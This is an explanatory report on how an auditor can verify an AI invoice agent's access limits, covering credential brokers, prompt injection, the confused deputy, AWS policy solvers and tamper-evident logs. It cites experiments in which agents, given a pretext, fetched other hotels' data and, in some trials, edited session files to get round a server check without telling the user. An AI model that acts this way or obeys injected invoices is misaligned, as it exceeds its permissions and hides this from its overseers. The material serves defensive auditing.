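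The auditor can also run tests from inside the sandbox. Kenney and colleagues, who work for the vendor Corvic, published a useful template in September 2026. They ran 16 probes against Corvic's own vault and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. For a positive control, code in the sandbox called GitHub without a credential and received an authenticated answer, so the vault must have added the credential. For negative controls, the code called three services that echo back whatever they receive, and no credential appeared in the replies. A call to OpenAI, for which the sandbox had no credential, failed for lack of authentication. An auditor needs both kinds of control, because a sandbox with no working network would pass every negative control.

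The remaining probes searched for secrets within the agent's reach. The researchers found none in 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials. They also tried the two internal addresses from which programs on Google's and Amazon's clouds can fetch credentials, and neither responded. All 16 probes gave the expected result. However, a connector to an economic-data service failed because the vault put the key in a header and the service required it in the URL. No secret leaked, but a developer who needs that service to work may well paste the key into the sandbox.

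Sixteen probes on one day are a small sample, and the researchers didn't test redirects, which can carry a request from an approved host to another one. They also didn't check whether the vault's log was complete. For the invoice agent, an auditor should also try direct connections that ignore the proxy settings, one to an outside address and one to the payroll database, and confirm that both fail.

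### The confused deputy

The main objection to credential isolation is that an agent can misuse a credential without reading it. Docker, for example, keeps private SSH keys, which people use to log in to remote machines and sign code, on the host. But any process in the sandbox can have the host sign with a key, so anyone who controls the agent can use the key even though they can't copy it.

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A program with broad permissions, the deputy, acts on a request from someone who lacks those permissions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem for agents using a set R of permitted (party, resource) pairs. It occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user and R contains (agent, resource) but not (user, resource). In the paper's example, which is close to the payroll case, a user with no access to the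 personnel database asks for all employee salaries, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, fetches them.

That definition doesn't quite fit a fraudster who emails an invoice, because the fraudster isn't an authenticated user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses a wider definition in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which covers any less-privileged attacker who gets a privileged component to make a request. He argued in December 2025 that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that language models are "inherently confusable" because they are open to prompt injection. He advises assuming that an attacker can operate every tool the agent has, and limiting those tools with safeguards that don't depend on a model.

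Experiments with brokers have provided much more evidence about credential theft than about misuse. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) compared their broker with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. In tests with prompts designed to extract a web API key, both of those systems leaked it in every trial and the broker never did. In tests with prompts designed to make the agent use a credential outside its permitted scope, no system failed, even without a broker, so the experiment couldn't show whether the broker prevents misuse. Kenney and colleagues scored threats before and after adding their vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated on a five-point scale. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the vendor's own judgments rather than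 measurements, but they show that even the vendor considers its vault much less effective against excessive permissions than against exposed secrets.

### Limits on what the broker will do

The usual solution is for the broker to check what each request does as well as where it goes. CapSeal's broker gives the agent permission for one kind of action, such as a POST request (which submits data) to a single address. It checks the method, host and path, then the size and headers, and rejects any credential the agent has added. Finally, it compares the body of the request with a template of permitted fields. For remote commands, it limits the agent to a specified machine, user account, command and number of arguments. In the researchers' local tests, these checks added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request.

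With rules like these, the invoice agent's broker could allow only requests that read a purchase order. The agent could not then reach payroll through the broker, even if an invoice had completely misled the model.

The arguments an agent supplies are harder to control. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software that serves many hotels. The agents worked for users who were entitled to see several hotels' data, but each task concerned only one hotel. In the first version, the agent named the hotel it wanted and the server checked that the user was entitled to it. When given a plausible business reason to look at another hotel, the agents tried to do so in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied the data every time. The checks worked as designed, because the user was entitled to both hotels' data. In the other 15 trials, all with newer GPT models,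 the agents declined, but the server would still have allowed the access.

In another version, the researchers removed the hotel from the arguments and had the server take it from the session. Across 56 trials, the server never accepted a call that named another hotel, but in 12 of them the agent got the data anyway. The test setup stored the session's hotel in a plain file, and the agent edited that file or wrote a new one and didn't tell the user. The company's real product stores the hotel in a signed token, and its server rejected every forged or altered token in the tests.

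The invoice company can apply the same idea by having the broker identify the supplier from the email's verified sender and return only that supplier's orders. If the agent could look up any order number, a fraudster could use an invoice to make it fetch a competitor's prices.

A payment entry can follow every rule, with the right fields and a plausible amount, and still name a fraudster's bank account. To catch this, the broker would need information about why the agent made the request. Surapani and colleagues argue that each decision should depend on where the content behind an action came from, as well as on who holds the authority, but a broker that receives only the finished request can't check where the content came from.

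David C recommends that a model that reads a party's text keep only that party's privileges, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Taken literally, the rule would stop the invoice agent from looking up orders while an invoice is in its context. The company would have to split the work so that a model with no access extracts the order number and ordinary code looks up the order.

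### What isolation establishes for the invoice agent

If the company closed the other routes and kept secrets out of the sandbox throughout March, it can attribute the agent's requests to the agent. It can do this even when the finance system accepts only a static key that doesn't identify the caller, because the broker's log records who made each request. The attribution is reliable only if the broker identifies its callers correctly. In the hotel experiment, some agents picked up a neighboring trial's session file, and the server logged their calls under that trial. As a result, one trial appeared to have leaked data that a different agent had taken. CapSeal guards against this by tying each permission to the process that requested it, so another process can't use it.

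The broker also gives the company a single point of control. The company can produce the broker's rules and their history to support the claim that the agent could not read payroll, and the auditor doesn't have to search every sandbox for stray copies of a key. If something goes wrong, an administrator can cut off the agent's access at the broker. The drawback is that a mistake or an intruder there affects every credential the broker holds. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products held up, while the proxy it wrote itself failed.

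Isolating credentials doesn't show that the agent used its access properly. Anthropic notes that after a poisoned document has steered an agent, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". If a poisoned invoice on 16 March led the agent to look up a competitor's order, the broker's entry would look like the one for order 4471, with the correct agent, a permitted address and a successful result.

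## Showing what a credential could have reached

A broker's rules list the addresses an agent may call. Whether a call succeeds depends on the system that holds the data, which usually combines permissions from several places. The invoice agent may have a role with its own permissions and also belong to a group that has more. The payroll data may have a separate list of who can read it, and the company may set limits for every account it owns. An auditor therefore needs to know the agent's effective permissions, meaning what it can do once the system has applied all these rules.

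### Two harmless policies that open a path

On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, a set of access rules is called a policy. An identity-based policy is attached to a user, group or role and lists what that identity may do. A resource-based policy is attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and lists who may use it. Other policies limit the permissions that anyone in the organization can receive. AWS refuses a request if any applicable policy explicitly denies it or if no policy allows it.

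Suppose the personnel department keeps payroll exports in a bucket called "finance-payroll", in its own AWS account, number 222. The invoice agent's role is in the accounts department's account, number 111. Two policies matter:

- The agent's role may read any bucket whose name begins with "finance-". An administrator wrote this rule when those buckets held only purchase orders.
- The payroll bucket lets account 111 read its files. Personnel added this so that one payroll accountant could check the monthly totals.

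The two policies together give the agent access to the payroll bucket, though neither does so alone. The bucket belongs to another account, so the agent's role can't open it without that account's permission. The bucket's policy grants access to the agent's whole account without mentioning the agent, which leaves the administrators of the agent's account to decide which of their users and roles receive it. The agent's role already has a rule broad enough to cover the bucket.

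### Asking a solver

AWS built a tool called Zelkova that translates individual policies into logic, so that a program can work out what each one allows. Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, describe how it turns each policy into a formula about the principal *p* (the identity making the request), the action *a* and the resource *r*. The two policies above become:

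- Agent's role, I(p, a, r): p = "111/invoice-agent" and a = "read" and r matches "finance-*"
- Payroll bucket, B(p, a, r): p = "111" and a = "read" and r matches "finance-payroll/*"

If nothing denies the request, AWS allows the agent to do *a* to *r* when

I(agent, a, r) ∧ [B(agent, a, r) ∨ B(111, a, r)]

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none. Here it would find a read of "finance-payroll/march.csv". The agent's role allows that read. The bucket's policy doesn't allow it for the agent by name, but it does for account 111, and that is enough.

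Checking each policy separately would miss this, because the bucket's policy on its own denies the agent access. Barnett and colleagues therefore built a second tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, on top of Zelkova. It also evaluates the bucket's policy with the account as the caller.

Suppose personnel now adds a rule that explicitly denies the agent. The formula gains the condition "and p is not 111/invoice-agent". No values can then satisfy the formula, so the solver reports that no such request exists. That result covers every possible file name in the bucket, including files that nobody has created yet.

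### How far the answer can be trusted

The proof is about a model of AWS's rules, so the model has to match the real system. Barnett and colleagues tested both on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the model's results matched the real system's every time. A third version, written from AWS's public documentation, missed two unusual cases, and AWS corrected the documentation. An auditor who had worked out permissions from that documentation could have got those cases wrong. The tests covered how AWS combines policies and relied on Zelkova's earlier testing for the rules inside each policy. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because AWS's authorization engine is closed source. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (2025) describes four years of work in which AWS also applied formal verification to the engine itself.

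Inside Amazon, a security tool uses the multi-policy analysis to list every identity that can access sensitive data such as payment and health records. The service handles about two million requests a week, with a median response time of 182 milliseconds. In June 2025, AWS released a related feature for customers, internal access findings in IAM Access Analyzer (AWS, 2025). The customer selects resources, and the feature lists the users and roles in the organization that can access them. It covers S3 storage buckets and two database services, DynamoDB and RDS. AWS notes that security teams previously had to review policies by hand or rely on pattern-matching tools.

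An auditor who receives a clean report needs to know which analysis produced it. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that external access analysis treats everyone inside the chosen organization as trusted, so it would not report the invoice agent's access to the payroll bucket. Internal access analysis would report that access, but only if the company had selected the bucket for analysis. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, internal analysis is unavailable to organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

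A payroll application may also have its own permission rules, which no AWS policy contains. Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, lets developers write such rules in a form that a solver can analyze. Imperial College London's *Cedar*, a summary of a talk on the language, describes the translation of Cedar rules into logic as sound and complete, so an analysis should neither miss a permitted request nor report one that the rules forbid. A company that rewrites its rules can also check that the new version permits exactly the same requests as the old. Cedar's developers proved properties of a model of its engine, then ran millions of automated tests to compare the model with the running code. *Cedar* (2024) reports that AWS uses the language at scale in its own products.

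Tools for other platforms are less developed. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) found little dedicated research on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *CloudSec* (2023) offers an open-source framework that users can extend to other policy languages, but its solvers slowed sharply on some problems. A company with data on several platforms may have to combine the results by hand. It also has to repeat the analysis for every credential the agent could use, including any missing from the company's inventory.

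### Covering the time between snapshots

The solver's answer applies to one set of policies at one moment. Given the settings on 1 March and a dated record of every later change, the auditor can repeat the query after each one:

| Time | Change | Could the agent now read payroll data? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 00:00 | Starting state, with the payroll bucket closed to account 111 | No |
| 12 March, 15:00 | An administrator adds the agent to a group with payroll access | Yes |
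| 13 March, 10:00 | The administrator removes it | No, once existing tokens expire |
| 20 March, 09:30 | Personnel opens the bucket to account 111 | Yes |
| 20 March, 16:45 | Personnel explicitly denies the agent | No |

The agent's own role didn't change all month, so a history of that role alone would show nothing wrong. The record also has to cover group membership, the policies on the payroll data and any organization-wide limits.

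Regular scans can't replace this record. AWS's internal access analysis runs daily, so a scan at midnight would have found the first opening and missed the second. AWS updates external access findings after each policy change, but the update can take up to 30 minutes, or up to 24 hours if the change was to an organization's resource control policy. At the median speed that Barnett and colleagues report, repeating the query after each of 300 changes would take about a minute in total.

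The auditor can partly test the history by applying all its changes to the starting state and comparing the result with the actual settings on 31 March. A mismatch means a change is missing. A match is weaker evidence, because the history could be missing both a change that opened access and the one that closed it.

### Requests that should fail

An auditor can also use the agent's credential to request payroll data and confirm that the system refuses. This tests the running system, so it can reveal a database that doesn't enforce its own rules or a route that the policy analysis left out. As with the probes of Corvic's vault, the auditor needs a positive control, such as reading a purchase order with the same credential, because the system would also refuse an expired token.

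Random requests are a poor way to look for gaps because most are meaningless. Barnett and colleagues instead generated tests for each combination of policy types and outcomes. An auditor can similarly try each route to payroll, such as the agent's role, its groups, the export bucket and the backups. The reason for a refusal also matters, because one broad new permission could later open access if no policy currently allows the request, but not if a policy explicitly denies it.

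Some tests should use values that the policy's author probably didn't expect. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) gives an example from AWS's service for internet-connected devices. A policy lets each device subscribe only to a message channel named after itself, and forbids any device to call itself "private". A device can still reach the channel "/private" by calling itself "#", which is a wildcard in the messaging protocol. The policy then lets it subscribe to "/#", which matches every channel whose name begins with a slash. An agent that can choose its own session or project name might get around a similar rule.

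An auditor can test a restriction by using the agent's credential to request a payroll record it shouldn't be able to read. If the request succeeds, the test itself exposes payroll data, so the auditor should request the record of an invented employee, stored under the same rules as the real ones. A refusal in June doesn't show that the system would have refused the same request in March. Unless the company was already running scheduled tests in March, the auditor has to recreate the March settings in a copy of the system and run the test there.

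### Finding permissions an agent doesn't need

A solver can check whether the agent can read payroll because somebody has already decided that it shouldn't, but deciding which of its other permissions are excessive requires a judgment about its task. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *CatchBench* whether automated methods can make that judgment from an agent's declared configuration, before the agent runs. They collected 1,187 configurations from six sources and labeled 2,893 of the 6,734 capabilities in them as unnecessary.

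The measure of performance was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of flagged capabilities that are unnecessary, and recall (R) is the share of unnecessary capabilities that the method flags. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Flagging every capability gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.430, for an F1 of 0.601. A combination of five simple rules that compare words in the task with words in the capabilities had a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.511, for an F1 of 0.654. The rules therefore did only slightly better than flagging everything, and nearly half of their warnings were false.

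The pooled score hides large differences between sources:

| Source | How the researchers decided what was unnecessary | F1, flagging everything | F1, combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI agent definitions | Two language models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n workflow templates | Two language models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP tool servers | Two language models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent security tests | Attackers' tools counted as unnecessary | 0.750 | 0.961 |
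| SWE-agent coding runs | The agent didn't use it in one recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic configurations | The researchers had added it deliberately | 0.763 | 0.842 |

The rules scored highest on InjecAgent, whose configurations always list the necessary tool first. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest therefore scores 1.000 without using any information about what the tools do. On the MCP and SWE-agent data, the combined rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. One MCP server accounts for 622 capabilities, about 9% of the collection. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a parsing error discarded a language model's answers for that server and four small configurations, which lowered the model's pooled F1 from 0.695 to 0.659.

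F1 also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which doesn't suit an auditor checking a claim that an agent could not reach something. That language model had a higher F1 than the combined rules, but it missed 16% of the unnecessary capabilities, while the rules missed 9%. An auditor could use either method to choose permissions for a person to review, but shouldn't treat an unflagged permission as safe.

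The SWE-agent labels share a weakness with AWS's reports of unused access, which list permissions a role hasn't used for a set number of days. An agent may need a permission only at the end of each quarter, so a report could list it as unused before then. Those reports help a company remove permissions it no longer needs, but they don't support its claim that the agent could not read payroll in March.

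### When the data moves

Salary data can reach the invoice agent even if its credential never opened the payroll database or the export bucket. An accountant might copy a payroll table into a spreadsheet in the purchase-order folder, or a payroll agent with legitimate access might include salaries in a reply to the invoice agent. In both cases the solver would correctly report that the invoice agent could not read the payroll database.

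Analyzing everyone's permissions together can reveal such routes. Ceragioli and colleagues built a tool that graphs which connected devices can send messages to which others, then looks for chains of messages. They tested it on an invented smart building with 17 devices, where information from a first-floor door lock was supposed to stay within that floor's door system. The tool found that the lock's information could reach a second-floor light bulb, because the bulbs' policy let one bulb receive messages meant for another. With 258 real policies, the tool took about a minute to build the graph and then answered 1,000 questions about possible chains in less than a tenth of a second.

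The tool assumes that a device may pass on anything it receives. This suits agents well, because a prompt injection can change what an agent does without changing its permissions. But it also produces false alarms. If the payroll agent can write to a folder that the invoice agent reads, the graph contains a path between them, even if the payroll agent has only ever saved meeting notes there. Adding people makes this worse, since any clerk who can read payroll and email the invoice agent also creates a path. The researchers did not address devices joining or leaving the system, which they left to future work, but agents may start other agents mid-task.

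An agent's memory can also retain data after the agent loses access to the source. If the invoice agent read salaries on 12 March and saved them in notes that it keeps between runs, it would still have them after the administrator removed its access on the 13th. The company would have to inspect or clear those notes before claiming that the agent could no longer see payroll data. Surapani and colleagues say that each access decision should take into account where content came from, and they include memory entries in that content.

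The company can make its claim easier to check by naming the payroll database and every known copy, instead of "payroll records" in general. Even then, an agent could work out payroll information from data it is allowed to read. If the invoice agent can see a department's total wages for February and March, and the only change between them is that one person left, the difference is that person's salary. Surapani and colleagues list limits on this kind of aggregation among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

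## Making changes to a log detectable

Somebody at the company can edit both the history of permission changes and the payroll database's access log. If the administrator who gave the invoice agent payroll access on 12 March deletes the record of that change in June, the auditor will find nothing wrong. Cryptography can expose the deletion if the auditor holds evidence that the administrator can't change.

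### Chaining entries together

The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, || joins two pieces of data, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose the company's log has three entries for the afternoon of 12 March, and somebody later rewrites the second. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

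| i | Original entry | h_i | Entry after the edit | Recomputed h_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:10, agent reads order 4471 | 3f9a | Same | 3f9a |
| 2 | 15:20, agent reads salary of employee 88 | c17e | 15:20, agent reads order 4472 | 58d0 |
| 3 | 15:30, agent enters a payment | 7b42 | Same | e906 |

If the editor changes only the text of entry 2, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 58d0 where the file has c17e. Every later hash also differs from the one in the file, including the hash for entry 3, whose text hasn't changed.

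But the formula contains no secret, so an operator who controls the whole file can replace c17e with 58d0 and 7b42 with e906, and the altered chain then passes every check. An ordinary laptop can do this for a million entries in seconds. Removing entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain without it. Signatures don't help if the company is the suspect, because it can sign the new hashes too.

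The auditor can catch this only with a copy of 7b42 that somebody saved before the edit. That hash depends on all three entries, and in a longer log the latest hash depends on every entry. The auditor therefore needs to keep one short hash safe instead of a copy of the whole log.

### Keys that an intruder can't recover

In the late 1990s, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and separately Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, worked out how to protect older entries from an intruder who takes over the logging machine. Their schemes use a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that a program computes from an entry and a secret key. The machine replaces the key after every entry. A simple version works like this:

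1. The auditor and the logging machine start with the same secret key, K_1.
2. For entry i, the machine computes the tag MAC(K_i, entry_i) and stores it with the entry.
3. It computes the next key as K_(i+1) = H(K_i) and erases K_i.

Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 500 and finds K_501 in memory. They can forge every later entry, but to change entry 480 undetected they would need K_480, and nobody can feasibly reverse the hash function to get it from K_501. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward integrity. The auditor, who kept K_1, can compute all the keys and check all the tags.

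This protection depends on the machine really erasing its old keys. If a backup of the machine's memory contains K_300, an intruder who finds the backup can rewrite everything from entry 300 onwards.

Tags on individual entries also don't reveal whether the end of the log is missing. An intruder can delete entries 481 to 500 along with their tags, and the rest will still verify. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that storing a running tag for the whole log doesn't solve this if old versions of the tag sit unencrypted on the disk, because the intruder can cut the log back to entry 480 and restore the tag from that moment. Their system, Nitro, keeps one running tag in memory, XORs each new entry's MAC into it, and encrypts the copies it saves to disk. The intruder can't decrypt the old copy, and can't work back to it from the current tag without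 the erased keys. The auditor can also use the saved copies to find where the intact part of the log ends.

Forward integrity is useful to a company's security staff but much less useful to a regulator, because whoever set up the logging machine could have kept a copy of K_1 and could use it to rewrite the log from the beginning. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, object that this approach assumes the logger is honest until the break-in. They designed their own log to work without trusting the logger at any point.

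### Proofs from a tree of hashes

An auditor who saved a hash from a chain in March has to obtain every entry written since then to check that a June version continues the same log. Crosby and Wallach avoid this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For a log of eight entries it looks like this:

```
                 Root
           P             Q
        A     B       C     D
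       1 2   3 4     5 6   7 8
```

A hash tree is built by hashing each log entry, then hashing the results in pairs, level by level, until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes every hash above it. Most designs put a 0 in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the auditor has the root and wants to confirm entry 3. The company sends the entry and three hashes: A, Q and the hash of entry 4.

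1. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4 to get B.
2. They combine A and B to get P.
3. They combine P and Q, and compare the result with the root they hold.

If the company had altered entry 3, it would have to find other hashes that still led to the same root, which is infeasible.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains an older one unchanged. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. Entries 7 and 8 didn't exist yet, so the old root was the hash of P and C. The company now sends P, C and D. The auditor first hashes P and C together and checks that the result matches the old root. Then they hash C and D to get Q, hash P and Q, and check the result against the new root. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. The auditor can confirm this without reading any of them.

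An inclusion proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. Reaching a million entries takes about 20 doublings, so a proof for a log that size needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced proofs of about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million entries, compared with the roughly 800 megabytes they said a hash chain might need. Their proofs were larger than the hashes alone partly because each hash came with data for searching the log.

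The prototype's speed measurements are now mainly of historical interest. On one core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor, it added 1,750 entries per second and signed a new root for each. Signing took 83% of the time, and the researchers calculated that the rate would rise to 10,500 entries per second if another machine did the signing. The prototype could produce 8,600 proofs per second for recent entries in memory, but only 32 per second for entries scattered across the disk. It used SHA-1 hashes and 1,024-bit signatures, which are no longer considered secure.

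Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of tree (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*). Anyone can use these logs to find certificates issued by mistake or through fraud.

An ordinary inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, so it is of limited use to an auditor who wants to confirm that the agent did not read payroll. With a plain tree, the auditor has to read the whole log to confirm that an entry is absent. Google, which runs some of the Certificate Transparency logs, calls a check that requires downloading all the data a "full audit" and expects a small number of dedicated auditors to do it.

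Crosby and Wallach offer a shortcut they call Merkle aggregation. Suppose the payroll database marks each entry "payroll" or "not payroll" before submitting it to the log. Each hash in the tree is then marked "payroll" if either of the two items below it is, and "not payroll" otherwise. If the root is marked "not payroll", no entry in the log is marked "payroll". If the root is marked "payroll", the company can send only the branches that contain payroll entries, and the auditor can check that every omitted branch is marked "not payroll". This could spare the company from showing the auditor a million entries about its suppliers. The auditor still has to open a sample of entries to check that the marks are right, and the proof covers only events recorded in the log.

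### Checkpoints that someone else holds

All these proofs start from a root that the auditor already trusts. Log operators therefore publish signed checkpoints, which contain the number of entries, the root and usually the time. In Certificate Transparency, these are called signed tree heads. If an outside firm received the company's checkpoint on 31 March, the company can't alter a March entry in June and still produce a valid consistency proof from that checkpoint to the current one.

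A dishonest company can still keep two logs. It shows the regulator a log that omits the salary read at 15:20 and shows the personnel department the real one. Each reader gets a signed checkpoint, and every proof they ask for is valid, because each log is consistent with itself. They can discover the deception only by comparing checkpoints. If two checkpoints cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the company's signatures on both prove that it kept two versions.

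Readers therefore have to exchange checkpoints. In Crosby and Wallach's protocol, every system that submits an entry receives a new checkpoint and immediately passes it on to auditors. The scheme works if every checkpoint reaches at least one honest auditor who asks for a consistency proof. The payroll database, for example, could forward each checkpoint to the company's outside audit firm.

Independent witnesses can do this for all readers at once. A witness is an organization that stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the company produces a new checkpoint, it sends the witness a consistency proof linking it to the old one. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new checkpoint. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

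The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might cheat. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. To get two conflicting checkpoints accepted, the company needs eight signatures, four for each, so at least three witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If readers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, at least 2k − n witnesses have to cheat.

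Witnesses see only the log's size and root, so the company doesn't have to reveal any entries to them. This also means they can't tell whether an entry is true. They can't stop the company from running a second log under another name either, so the regulator needs to know in advance which log is official.

A timestamping authority offers weaker protection. It signs a hash of the log together with the current time, which proves that the log existed by then. It doesn't compare the hash with earlier ones, so it would stamp both of the company's logs.

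### Write-once storage

An auditor can use a log with witnesses to detect missing entries, but not to recover them. If the company wipes the disk, the auditor has a valid checkpoint but no log to compare with it. Write-once storage prevents this by blocking changes and deletions until a set date. Cloud providers sell it as an option for ordinary storage, and some record-keeping rules accept or require it.

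The auditor then has to trust the provider and its software. Crosby and Wallach made this objection to "write only" appliances, whose security depends on their working correctly, in the slides for their 2009 talk. Many write-once products are ordinary disks with software that rejects changes, so someone with full administrative rights and physical access to the disks may be able to get around that software. The auditor also has to check how the company set up the storage. If entries expire after 30 days, or an administrator can switch off the protection, the March log may have been deleted by June.

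Hashes let an auditor check the log without relying on the provider's claims about its storage. The company can combine the two methods by keeping the log in write-once storage at a cloud provider and sending its checkpoints to witnesses independent of the provider. To hide the salary read without a trace, the company would then have to get the provider to delete data and the witnesses to sign a false history.

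### The gap before an entry is sealed

With all these methods, an entry exists for some time before anything protects it. The length of this period depends on whom the auditor suspects.

An intruder can alter a log entry undetected only until the machine computes the entry's tag. Linux can log every system call, which is a program's request to the operating system for something such as opening a file. Ordinary audit software queues these records and writes them to disk slightly later. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier researchers had shown that an intruder could take control of a machine quickly enough to alter the records of the break-in while they were still in the queue.

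Nitro computes the tag inside the operating system's kernel, as part of handling the system call, and replaces the key immediately. By the time the intruder controls the machine, the key used to tag the record of the break-in no longer exists. The record may stay in memory for roughly another second, because Nitro collects records from each processor core every 200 milliseconds and sends them towards the disk once a second. An intruder can delete the record during that time, but the running tag will then no longer match the log. In 20 runs of each of two attack scenarios, Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the entries that were still intact.

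Sealing every record takes time, and a busy machine may drop records that it can't process fast enough. The researchers measured this with seven demanding workloads, such as a simulated mail server:

| System | Seals each record? | Share of log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2, an earlier design | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tags added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
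| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2% |

QuickLog2 is built on Linux's standard audit software, which discards records under heavy load. Adding tags to eAudit, a fast logger that doesn't normally use them, made it lose far more data. Nitro did better because its records are much smaller and each processor core has its own key and running tag, so the cores don't have to wait for each other. An invoice agent would rarely load a machine this heavily, but other programs on the same machine might. The log of the agent's actions could then lose records too, and the tags on the remaining records would still be valid.

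Fast sealing does little against a dishonest operator, who may have kept the first key. Such an operator can change an entry undetected until a checkpoint covering it leaves the company. If the company sends a checkpoint every hour on the hour, it has until 16:00 to remove the record of the 15:20 salary read without detection.

More frequent checkpoints shorten this gap. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, calculated what that would cost for an agent that produces one log entry per second and records its checkpoints on Ethereum, a public blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers maintain, which makes it very hard for any one party to alter. The researchers compared Ethereum itself with a cheaper network that bundles transactions before recording them there:

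| Entries per checkpoint | Longest gap | Fees for 100,000 entries on Ethereum | Fees on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The fee estimates are based on the computing work measured for each checkpoint on a test network, multiplied by assumed prices, so actual fees will differ. A real agent also works in bursts. If it produced 50 entries and then stopped for the weekend, a rule of one checkpoint per 100 entries would leave those 50 unprotected until Monday. The company should therefore also set a maximum time between checkpoints. An operator could hold back a checkpoint on purpose, so someone outside the company has to notice when one is late.

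### Three designs for agents

Three proposals from 2026 apply these methods to agents. The Agent Flight Recorder logs each tool call, the rules checked, any human approval and the result. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records what agents do on a person's own computer. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, and no working group has adopted it.

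| Design | How it protects entries | Reported cost | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | A hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 entries, and checkpoints on a blockchain | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, plus blockchain fees | The recorder until a break-in, and after that the blockchain or an outside copy |
| Right to History | One Merkle tree for the whole log | About 1.3 milliseconds for most actions; proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries | The recording program, the hardware and anyone with full control of the computer |
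| Agent Audit Trail | A separate hash chain for each session, with optional signatures | About 2 milliseconds per entry with a signature; 500 to 2,000 bytes | Whoever writes and stores the log, unless they deposit hashes elsewhere |

This overhead hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for its language model to respond. The Agent Flight Recorder's 48 microseconds per entry include the 20 that plain logging took. Roughly one entry in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder also had to prepare a blockchain transaction. PunkGo writes every action to a database before continuing, so it handled about 400 actions per second, fewer than Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype. That is still plenty for one person's agents. A bigger problem is that PunkGo loads every hash in the log to produce a single proof. This took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries, and Zhang had to abandon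 a test with 100,000. The proofs are as small as they should be, but this version can't produce them efficiently for a large company's log.

The designs differ much more in whom they protect against. PunkGo protects the log from agents, which can submit actions but can't edit earlier entries. Zhang explicitly excludes protection against anyone with full control of the computer, who could stop the program, change the database and rebuild the tree. PunkGo can export signed checkpoints, but it has no arrangement for another party to keep them. The log would help a person find out what their own agent had done, but it wouldn't convince a regulator who suspects that person. PunkGo also doesn't log the attempts it rejects, so an agent's failed attempt to open payroll wouldn't appear in the log.

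Bindschaedler and colleagues tested which parts of their design catch which kinds of tampering. They edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. With the hash chain alone, the verifier caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, but missed the edit and the deletion that affected the last entry. With the Merkle trees added, it caught all of these changes. They also created alternative versions of the log that began with the same entries, and the verifier caught these only with the checkpoints on the blockchain.

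The results without the blockchain overstate how well those setups detect tampering. The edits left the later hashes unchanged, so the hash chain exposed them. An operator who also recomputed the hashes and the trees would have passed every check in those setups. The invoice company controls its own recorder and could do this, so only the results with outside checkpoints apply to it.

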